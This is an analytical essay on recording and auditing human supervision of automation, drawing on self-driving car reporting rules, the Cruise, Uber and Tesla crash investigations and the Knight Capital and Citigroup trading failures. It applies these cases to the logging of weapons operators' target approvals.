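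Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) did this for Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox, four of the 34 manufacturers that reported disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019. It treated disengagements as recurring events, much as an engineer might treat breakdowns. In the published totals, Cruise went from about 86 disengagements in 447,621 miles to 68 in 831,040, a fall in the rate much too large to put down to chance. Waymo improved from 11,017 miles per disengagement to 13,219, but a change of that size would turn up by chance about one time in five. Even a real change in the rate might come from new roads or new instructions to drivers.

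Researchers could also use the reports to separate automatic disengagements, which the software initiates, from manual ones, which the driver initiates. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a review of earlier studies, describes one using data up to 2019 in which automatic disengagements became rarer as companies gained experience, while the rate of manual ones stayed high. The study attributed this to people's continuing distrust of the technology. That explanation may be right, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that companies may change the threshold at which the software disengages. Software that disengages less readily will produce fewer automatic disengagements and may leave the driver to intervene more often.

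According to the same 2024 review, researchers found that the written descriptions were very repetitive and often had too little detail to reconstruct what had happened. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, collected better data for *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) by running their own vehicles for four months and mapping where people intervened. Unlike a yearly total, such a map can reveal a junction that the software keeps getting wrong.

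The reports did have defenders. Baidu said that the rates were not very meaningful for comparing companies but were useful for following one company's progress, according to LINE Today. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* described the 2016 reports as a rare view of how much each company was testing, where, and what was going wrong. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the 2018 reports to argue that the cars were nowhere near ready for the public. The group's average of one takeover every 14 miles was a poor statistic, given Apple's share of the total, but without the reports it would have had only the companies' publicity to rely on. In February 2020 the DMV also enforced the duty to file by revoking the permits of two companies that had not sent in a report (California DMV, 2020).

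### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. The Cruise car was in commercial service, so disengagement reports would not have covered the crash. But its cameras recorded the whole incident, and more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning.

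Cruise met several agencies that day, and the participants disagree about what it showed them. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the video its officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information.

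Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, concluded that employees had played or tried to play the full 45-second video, but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials at three meetings from seeing it clearly. The employees had decided to let the "video speak for itself", so they never told the DMV about the dragging. Fortune (2024) reported that the lawyers criticised this as a "passive, nontransparent approach".

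The lawyers' account of the DMV meeting deserves some caution. A forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had played, and the lawyers interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the officials. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not describe those at General Motors, which was also a client of the law firm.

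Other parts of Cruise's conduct are harder to blame on a bad connection. A staff member at the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) declared that a Cruise representative had described the car as stopping immediately and had not offered any video. Cruise employees say the commission declined an offer to see it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, although it had sent the agency the full video. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise later admitted providing a false record and agreed to pay another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

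Cruise's recording system had worked perfectly, but disclosure failed because the company held the recording and decided how to present it, while the DMV had to rely on a video call. After an airliner crash, the investigating agency takes the recorders, so the airline cannot choose how much of the recording investigators see. A military inspector who received only a unit's briefing on a strike would be in the same position as the DMV.

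### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026 California adopted rules that ended disengagement reports. The DMV concluded in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report four other measures, some of which also cover commercial service.

| Measure | What companies report | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the automation from driving reliably | Testing and commercial service |
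| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and commercial service |
| Hard braking | A car in autonomous mode slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Testing only |
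| Total miles | Vehicle miles travelled | Testing and commercial service |

Companies must also report crashes to the DMV whatever permit they hold, including for commercial service, which was previously exempt. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet, area or hours, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit. The new rules may not last in this form, since a truck drivers' union has promised to challenge them in court, according to Inside Global Tech.

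The braking measure resembles an event in flight data monitoring. Software can detect it from the car's own data, so it does not depend on a company's opinion of what safety required. It can still miss events on many of the streets where cars meet pedestrians, because those streets have speed limits below 35 mph.

Immobilisation reports give the DMV information that it had been getting from social media and news coverage. But the definition of immobilisation is also narrow, and does not appear to include a car that blocks a street for several minutes and then drives off by itself. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved. The Assembly's paper adds that the cars eventually completed their trips.

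The largest loss for an auditor of human supervision is the data on precautionary takeovers. Companies had complained about having to report routine deactivations unrelated to safety, and the DMV agreed to count only takeovers that follow a system failure. The DMV described the old rule as covering every deactivation, including precautionary ones. The old text was narrower, but it did cover a driver who took over because safety required it, even if nothing had malfunctioned.

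A test driver might see a child near the kerb, doubt that the car has detected the child, and take over. The new rules don't require a report of this if the software was working normally. The braking measure would probably miss it too, since it covers only braking in autonomous mode. The change is defensible for the DMV's purpose, which was to learn how reliable the cars were, but the record no longer includes cases in which a driver disagreed with what a normally working car was doing.

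### Counting interventions by weapons operators

A military that counted only system failures would miss the same cases. If an operator rejects a proposed target because the van looks wrong, and the software has no fault, that rejection is some of the best evidence of judgment a log can contain. The log should therefore include every rejection, correction and abort, whatever the reason. It should also record how long the operator took to respond to a warning and what the intervention prevented, which California either stopped asking for or never required. What the intervention prevented may be easier to find out than it is on the road, because analysts can keep watching a van that was not struck.

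As with hasty approvals, interventions would best be measured against the number of proposals that operators saw, broken down by type of target and conditions. Even then, a low rate of intervention is ambiguous. Suppose two units each receive 2,000 proposals, and one rejects 80 while the other rejects 20. If the software was wrong 100 times in each unit, the second unit missed at least 80 errors. But if the second unit worked in open desert, where the software was wrong only 25 times, it may have caught four errors in every five, just like the first. An auditor could tell these cases apart by having someone independent check a random sample of the approved targets, though many units will have too few engagements for a firm answer. Counting interventions would also not show whether operators were paying attention when they approved targets, which needs a different kind of sensor.

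Commanders and manufacturers would be tempted to present a falling number of interventions as proof that the software was improving, as Waymo did in 2019. Operators who knew this would have a reason to let doubtful proposals through. A test driver who tolerates a doubtful maneuver can still grab the wheel if the car makes a mistake, but a weapons operator who lets a doubtful proposal through may be unable to recall the weapon.

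## Monitoring the driver who supervises the automation

Carmakers have added sensors that monitor people using driver-assistance systems, because a count of takeovers cannot show whether a driver was paying attention the rest of the time.

Level 2 systems, as the engineering body SAE calls them, steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in when the car makes a mistake. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. UN Regulation 171, which sets rules for such systems, leaves responsibility for driving with the driver (UNECE, 2024). At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over.

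### Hands and eyes

Many cars check whether the driver is paying attention by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. Someone holding the wheel usually turns it slightly, so the software warns the driver if the sensor detects no force for a while. In a Tesla, a message flashes first and then chimes sound. A driver who keeps ignoring these warnings loses automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

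A torque sensor can miss a hand that rests lightly on the wheel, and some owners have defeated it by hanging a weight there. It also cannot detect where the driver is looking. In 11 crashes that NHTSA examined, the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention warning until the last minute before the crash, and four gave none at all.

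Other cars use an infrared camera to track the driver's head and eyes. General Motors' Super Cruise flashes a light on the steering wheel when the driver looks away too long, then adds more urgent warnings, and finally stops the car. EU rules require new cars to warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds at lower speeds. TRL's *Driver State Monitoring Technology Review* cites industry sources who said camera systems had improved greatly within two or three years. But sunglasses can still hide the eyes, and software that falls back on head position may miss a glance at a phone.

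A camera also cannot detect a driver who looks at a hazard without reacting to it. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars described test-track experiments in which 76 people supervised a very reliable automated car for about 30 minutes before it failed to avoid an object in its path. Twenty-one drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the object even though they were looking at it, so a gaze log would have shown them supervising properly until impact. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor an explanation of the car's limits prevented these crashes. Some of the drivers had apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

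### How drivers adapt to warnings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, published a study in 2024 of 14 people who were new to Autopilot and each drove a Tesla for a month. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. For about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but had not moved it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and escalations to more urgent warnings fell by almost two-thirds after the first week.

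The drivers had learned to satisfy the sensor but were not necessarily more attentive. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if a system teaches them that this is what paying attention means. In a companion study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo for a month and were more likely to do other things while driving when its assistance system was on.

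Both studies were small, and neither compared drivers who received warnings with similar drivers who received none, so they are better evidence of how people adapt than of how many crashes monitoring prevents. The institute also rated 14 systems in 2024 on their safeguards against misuse and gave 11 its lowest rating.

### What cars must store

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data on a car's speed, braking and other functions around a crash. It constantly updates a temporary memory and saves the contents if a crash occurs. US rules have required recorders to keep five seconds of data from before the crash, and in December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds. The recorder does not have to store where the driver was looking.

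UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, requires a data storage system for automated driving. The system logs the time and type of certain events, such as the automation switching on or off, issuing a takeover request, or beginning an emergency manoeuvre. The log can show that the automation issued a takeover request because the driver was unavailable, but its main purpose is to establish whether the person or the automation was driving.

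Regulation 171 covers Level 2 cars and includes a chapter on monitoring how their systems perform in use. It entered into force on 22 September 2024 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). A later working paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* proposes adding a data storage system for these cars too. This would fill a gap that is odd, given that the driver's attention matters more at Level 2 than at Level 3.

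In the United States, NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. The 30-second window means a company must report such a crash even if the automation switched off just before impact.

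The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA had said it would propose a permanent rule. In May 2026 the agency sought approval, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, to reinstate the reporting requirements for three years with changes. An earlier amendment had reduced what companies must report. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports argued that mandatory reports remained essential to the agency's safety work.

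The reports do not include the miles driven with the automation on, so they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. Companies may not know about every crash. Tesla largely receives automatic data only from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to US police.

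### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combined the car's data with video from a camera facing the operator.

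| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back its response for a second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| 1.0 | Still holding back | Looks up |
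| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automation disengages | Turns the wheel |

The operator looked down for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash. The operator glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes.

The video could not show what the operator was looking at, because the camera did not capture the bottom of the console. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's log showed no input from her at that time, and a streaming company's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that she had been looking at her phone. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the show and was checking work messages on another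 phone, but on either account she was not watching the road.

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. A warning after 3.5 seconds of looking down would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. At 44 mph and the deceleration that police measured, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, so braking had to begin 1.1 seconds before impact. That would have left the operator about 1.4 seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake, which might have been just enough. A warning after five seconds would have come too late to stop the car.

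Uber had the video it needed to identify the problem earlier, but supervisors rarely watched it. They usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, and the company could not document how often they checked. From April 2017 to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because the checks were not random, that number does not show how common phone use was among its operators. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier.

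Other decisions by Uber had made the operator's attention more important. The company had removed the second operator from each car in autumn 2017, and it switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, its braking system avoided the collision in 17. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. It also noted that people get worse at spotting automation failures as the failures become rarer.

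Only the operator faced prosecution. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator, whom a grand jury had indicted for negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The system also sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video.

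### The Autopilot investigation and recall

Before August 2023, NHTSA reviewed 956 Tesla crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside many because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully on. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people.

NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19. Where investigators could determine the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In more than half of these 109 crashes, a recorder that kept only the five seconds before impact would have missed the moment when the hazard came into view.

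These drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for paying attention, so NHTSA concluded that the criteria were too weak. The sample contained only crashes, so it could not show how often drivers had looked up in time to avoid one, but NHTSA did not need that figure to find a defect. The agency also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called it an outlier that combined weak monitoring with permissive automation. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its steering, which could discourage drivers from steering at all. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed.

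In another 111 crashes, the driver appeared to have turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. Anyone who read only the log of the driver's inputs could conclude that the driver meant to take control, although the driver may have thought the car was still steering. The Asiana 214 pilot made a similar mistake about the autothrottle.

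Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023. According to Quartz, it covered more than 2 million vehicles, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. The only remedy was a software update that added warnings and suspended drivers from using automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the update worked. By then Tesla had reported 20 crashes in cars that had apparently received the update, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Investigates Whether Tesla Autopilot Recall Did Enough*. Without figures for the miles driven before and after the update, that count is weak evidence of whether drivers became more attentive.

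### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road but left the automatic steering on.

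In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut him out for inattention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's records of this misuse were much stronger evidence of a dangerous habit than any single glance away from the road, but the company had not retrained him or significantly restricted his use of the system.

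The case also became a dispute over the collision snapshot, a file of what the car's cameras and software had detected. The car uploaded it to Tesla within moments of the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, an engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the uploaded copy as well.

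The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers but relied on Tesla to read them. About two months after the crash, an investigator took them to a Tesla service centre, where a technician said the data were corrupted. Tesla later told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot. In October 2024 a hacker working for the lawyers found it in a copy of the car's memory, along with proof that Tesla had received it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) says that Tesla had the data all along.

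The victims' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding the evidence, while Tesla called its failure to find the file an honest mistake. The judge did not find enough evidence of intent, but ordered Tesla to pay the cost of recovering the data. The police physically held the record for more than five years but could not use it. An inspector who seized a weapon's computer would have the same problem if only the manufacturer could read it.

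Once recovered, the snapshot helped both sides. It showed that the car had detected the parked vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, a car covers either distance in less than two seconds. Tesla argued that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road, and the victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned him.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the verdict supports the claims that Tesla monitored drivers too weakly and that it should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads. The missing data may also have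 influenced the jury, so the verdict does not establish how good driver monitoring has to be. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and business groups asked the appeals court in July to overturn the award, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

### Gaze in the invented engagement

In the invented engagement, a gaze tracker could show whether the operator looked mostly at the sensor feed or only at the approval button in the four seconds before approving the target. If the operator never looked at the feed, the auditor would have good evidence that they did not use it to judge the target. But an operator who did look might still have missed what mattered, as the 21 drivers did on Volvo's test track.

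The tracker would also have limited precision. An error of one degree is realistic for a tracker at a desk, and amounts to about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. That is precise enough to show whether the operator was looking at the sensor feed or a map beside it, but perhaps not whether they were looking at a van or a person standing next to it. The tracker would be more informative during the 31 seconds of flight. If a warning appeared at 15 seconds and the record showed the operator looking at another screen until the strike, that would explain why they had not cancelled.

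Gaze data from many engagements could also help analysts set a minimum time for approvals by showing whether operators who looked at the feed for longer caught more of the errors. But some operators would look at the feed for the required time without paying attention, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

### Privacy and blame

Drivers have good reason to worry about cameras in their cars. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private images from customers' car cameras with one another. EU law requires distraction warning systems to process their data in a closed loop and delete them immediately. This protects drivers, but it also prevents investigators from using those data to find out where a driver was looking before a crash.

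Instead of video of the operator's face, a weapons station could store only which area of the screen they were looking at. An operator on duty also has a weaker claim to privacy than someone driving their own car. But gaze records can reveal tiredness or illness, and a commander might use them for unrelated decisions about the operator's career. A military would need to limit who could see the records and for what purpose, as the US services do with flight data.

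Monitoring can also place too much blame on the person being monitored. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The Uber operator fits this description only in part. She chose to take her eyes off the road, but her employer had designed a job that people do badly and rarely checked how she did it. A just-culture rule might not have protected her, since looking away for so long could count as gross negligence.

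The same records can expose failures by the organisation. The operator's video helped convict her, but the NTSB could also criticise Uber for having such footage and seldom watching it. McGee's strikeouts showed that he had ignored warnings and that Tesla had let him continue. Records of a weapons operator's gaze would need similar context, including how many proposals the operator had to handle each hour, what earlier warnings the monitoring produced, and which supervisors received them.

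## Records and human supervision in algorithmic trading

Nobody can follow trading software order by order, whereas a driver who watches the road can usually see what an assisted car is doing. On 1 August 2012 a faulty system at the US broker Knight Capital made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. People therefore supervise trading software with preset limits, alerts and the power to stop it. A weapon that attacked without approval for each target would need the same kind of supervision.

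Some firms have a trader approve orders before the software sends them. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, says this approval does not exempt a firm from the rules on algorithmic trading, because a computer still determines the price, timing or size of the order. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on whether an operator selected the target.

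### The EU rules, from testing to the kill function

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, sets out the detailed duties of trading firms. A firm must test a new algorithm away from the live system before using it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its release. The firm must also limit how many instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and how many exchanges it uses. For every material change to the software, the firm must record what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it.

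Once the algorithm is running, automatic controls check each order before it reaches an exchange. They block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume, and cap the number of messages. A throttle counts how often the algorithm has repeated a strategy and, at a preset number, disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm may send an order that the controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances and for that specific trade. Risk management staff must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

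The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader both monitor it in real time. Their system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. The people monitoring must respond "in a timely manner", but the regulation sets no specific deadline for them.

The firm must also have a kill function, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It cannot undo completed trades. The firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, so that staff can use the kill function selectively.

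### Order records and clocks

High-frequency traders must record every order immediately after sending it and keep the record for five years. The record includes the time of the decision to trade and a code for the person or algorithm responsible for that decision. Exchanges separately keep data on the orders they receive. An auditor can therefore identify who is responsible for one trade among millions, but the code does not show whether that person knew about the trade.

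Investigators can combine records from different firms only if the firms' clocks agree. EU standards from 2017, reproduced in the handbook of the FCA, a UK financial regulator, required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of universal time and record events to the microsecond. For voice trading, one second was enough. Two clocks within the 100-microsecond limit could still differ by up to 200 microseconds, so investigators could not be sure of the order of two events less than 200 microseconds apart.

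The EU replaced these standards with Delegated Regulation 2025/1155, which took effect on 23 November 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ five Level 2 measures relating to the consolidated tape* (2025). A 2024 amendment to the underlying law had already extended the duty to synchronise clocks beyond exchanges and their members to firms that publish trade data.

An auditor needs the clocks on a weapon and its console to agree, though timing a human decision doesn't require microsecond precision. In the invented engagement, the operator approved the target at 7 seconds and the weapon launched at 9. If the weapon's clock ran three seconds behind the console's, the combined record would show a launch at 6 seconds, before anyone had approved the attack. In combat, jammed or false time signals could cause such an error.

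### The US market access rule and audit trail

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to stop orders that are erroneous, duplicate, or above preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule leaves more to the broker's judgment than the EU regulation does, and does not specify a kill function or a deadline for alerts.

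The US has gone further than the EU in combining different firms' records. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, but regulators took almost five months to publish a full account. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that follows each order for shares or options from its origin to its execution or cancellation. Brokers and exchanges report to it separately, and the system links their reports so that regulators can spot missing or conflicting ones. The EU has no equivalent database of orders. Its similarly named "consolidated tape" is a feed of market prices and trades.

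Brokers originally had to report customers' identities to the US database, a requirement that raised privacy objections. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. That July, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how to fund the database.

### Knight Capital

Knight's loss began with Power Peg, a function that it had stopped using in 2003 but left in its order router. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work, according to the SEC's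 *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then sent orders without stopping, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

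Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could stop trading. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or generate alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff tried to repair the router while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight accumulated unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million on them.

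The SEC could trace the failure back through nine years of decisions about the software. It concluded that a simple second check of the installation or a procedure for handling the emails could have prevented the loss. It also faulted Knight for having no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The chief executive had not noticed this drafting error, so the signature was weak evidence that anyone senior had examined the controls. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

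The emails show that Knight sent its staff a warning 89 minutes before the market opened, but not that anyone read or understood it. A log of a weapon's warnings would need to include who received each one, when they opened it, and whether it looked different from routine messages. It should also record the effect of each intervention, since Knight's staff intervened and made things worse.

### Citigroup's mistaken order

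On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London securities business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars, creating an order for $444 billion. The UK's two main financial regulators reconstructed what happened next in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader checked the order's value in a single field, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because a data feed had failed, the software used a price of minus 1, and the field showed minus 58,000,000. The trader took this for the expected figure, although other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

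At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft blocks. The warning about the total value of the order was at the bottom of the list and, because of the failed feed, gave no figure. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up then showed that about $196 billion was left, and the trader clicked "OK".

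The orders began to reach the trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on the two pop-ups. Reading all 711 warnings in that time would have meant reading almost 18 a second. The trader also confirmed a sale of $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The log therefore proved that the trader had acknowledged the warnings and confirmed the sale, but not that the trader had understood either.

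Anyone reading this log would suspect a mistake, because the amount was absurd and the client's original request showed roughly what the trader intended. But if a weapons operator misread a screen and approved the wrong van as a target, the entry would look like any other approval. In the trading case, the regulators also knew what each field had displayed. If they had not known about the misleading figure of minus 58,000,000, the trader would have looked much more careless.

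Citigroup's monitoring teams did not catch the mistake either. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, the covering team called other desks and checked the news to find out why. Another team, whose software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

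The trader noticed an unexpected position at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4 per cent. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The regulators mainly criticised the firm's controls. Citigroup's London desk lacked the hard block on an order's total value that its New York desk had used since 2013, and which would have stopped the whole order. Staff had also loosened some limits without proper review. In March 2020, when markets were volatile, they raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5 to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed the new level until after the incident. The PRA also found that traders in another part of the business had changed a maximum-value limit 985 times between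 January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval.

After the 2022 crash, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls. They found that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but practices often differed and were not always robust. In a non-binding briefing of February 2026, ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. That is better than a single click, but the Citigroup trader might have typed 58 million into the same wrong field again. Asking for the total value in dollars would have been a better test, because the software could have compared the trader's answer with its own figure. A weapons console could similarly require the operator to identify a target before it displays the software's identification.

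### A second record in other hands

Neither Knight nor Citigroup could have hidden its trades by altering its own logs. The exchange records the buyer's order, the seller's order and the resulting trade. Brokers and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides until the trade settles, also keep records. The EU regulation requires firms to reconcile their logs with these outside records, in real time if the other parties supply them in real time. To falsify a trade, a firm would need help from organisations with their own money at stake.

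Comparing records can also expose a fault while it is happening. The account that filled up at Knight held trades that the exchanges had reported but Knight's systems could not match to customers' orders. These unmatched trades were the best warning Knight had, but they did not automatically stop the router.

Weapons have no such counterparty, because people under attack receive no record of the order that led to it. They may film a strike or photograph the crater, which can establish when and where a weapon hit and contradict a military that denies the strike, but can't show who approved the attack or what that person saw. Investigators could compare separate records from the weapon and its console, but the same military would normally hold both.

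Even in finance, records kept outside the firm cover what the machines did much better than how people supervised them. The exchanges recorded Citigroup's orders precisely but not the pop-ups or the misleading field. The regulators depended on Citigroup for information about those, much as the Florida police depended on Tesla to read the crashed car's data.

### Limits instead of approvals

Suppose a commander authorises a weapon system to attack rocket launchers inside a ten-kilometre square for two hours, with no one approving individual targets. An auditor would have no approval times to study. The important records would show who chose the area, the period and the types of target, what they knew about civilians there, and who later changed the limits. The auditor would also need to know who was watching the system, what alerts they received, and whether they could have stopped it.

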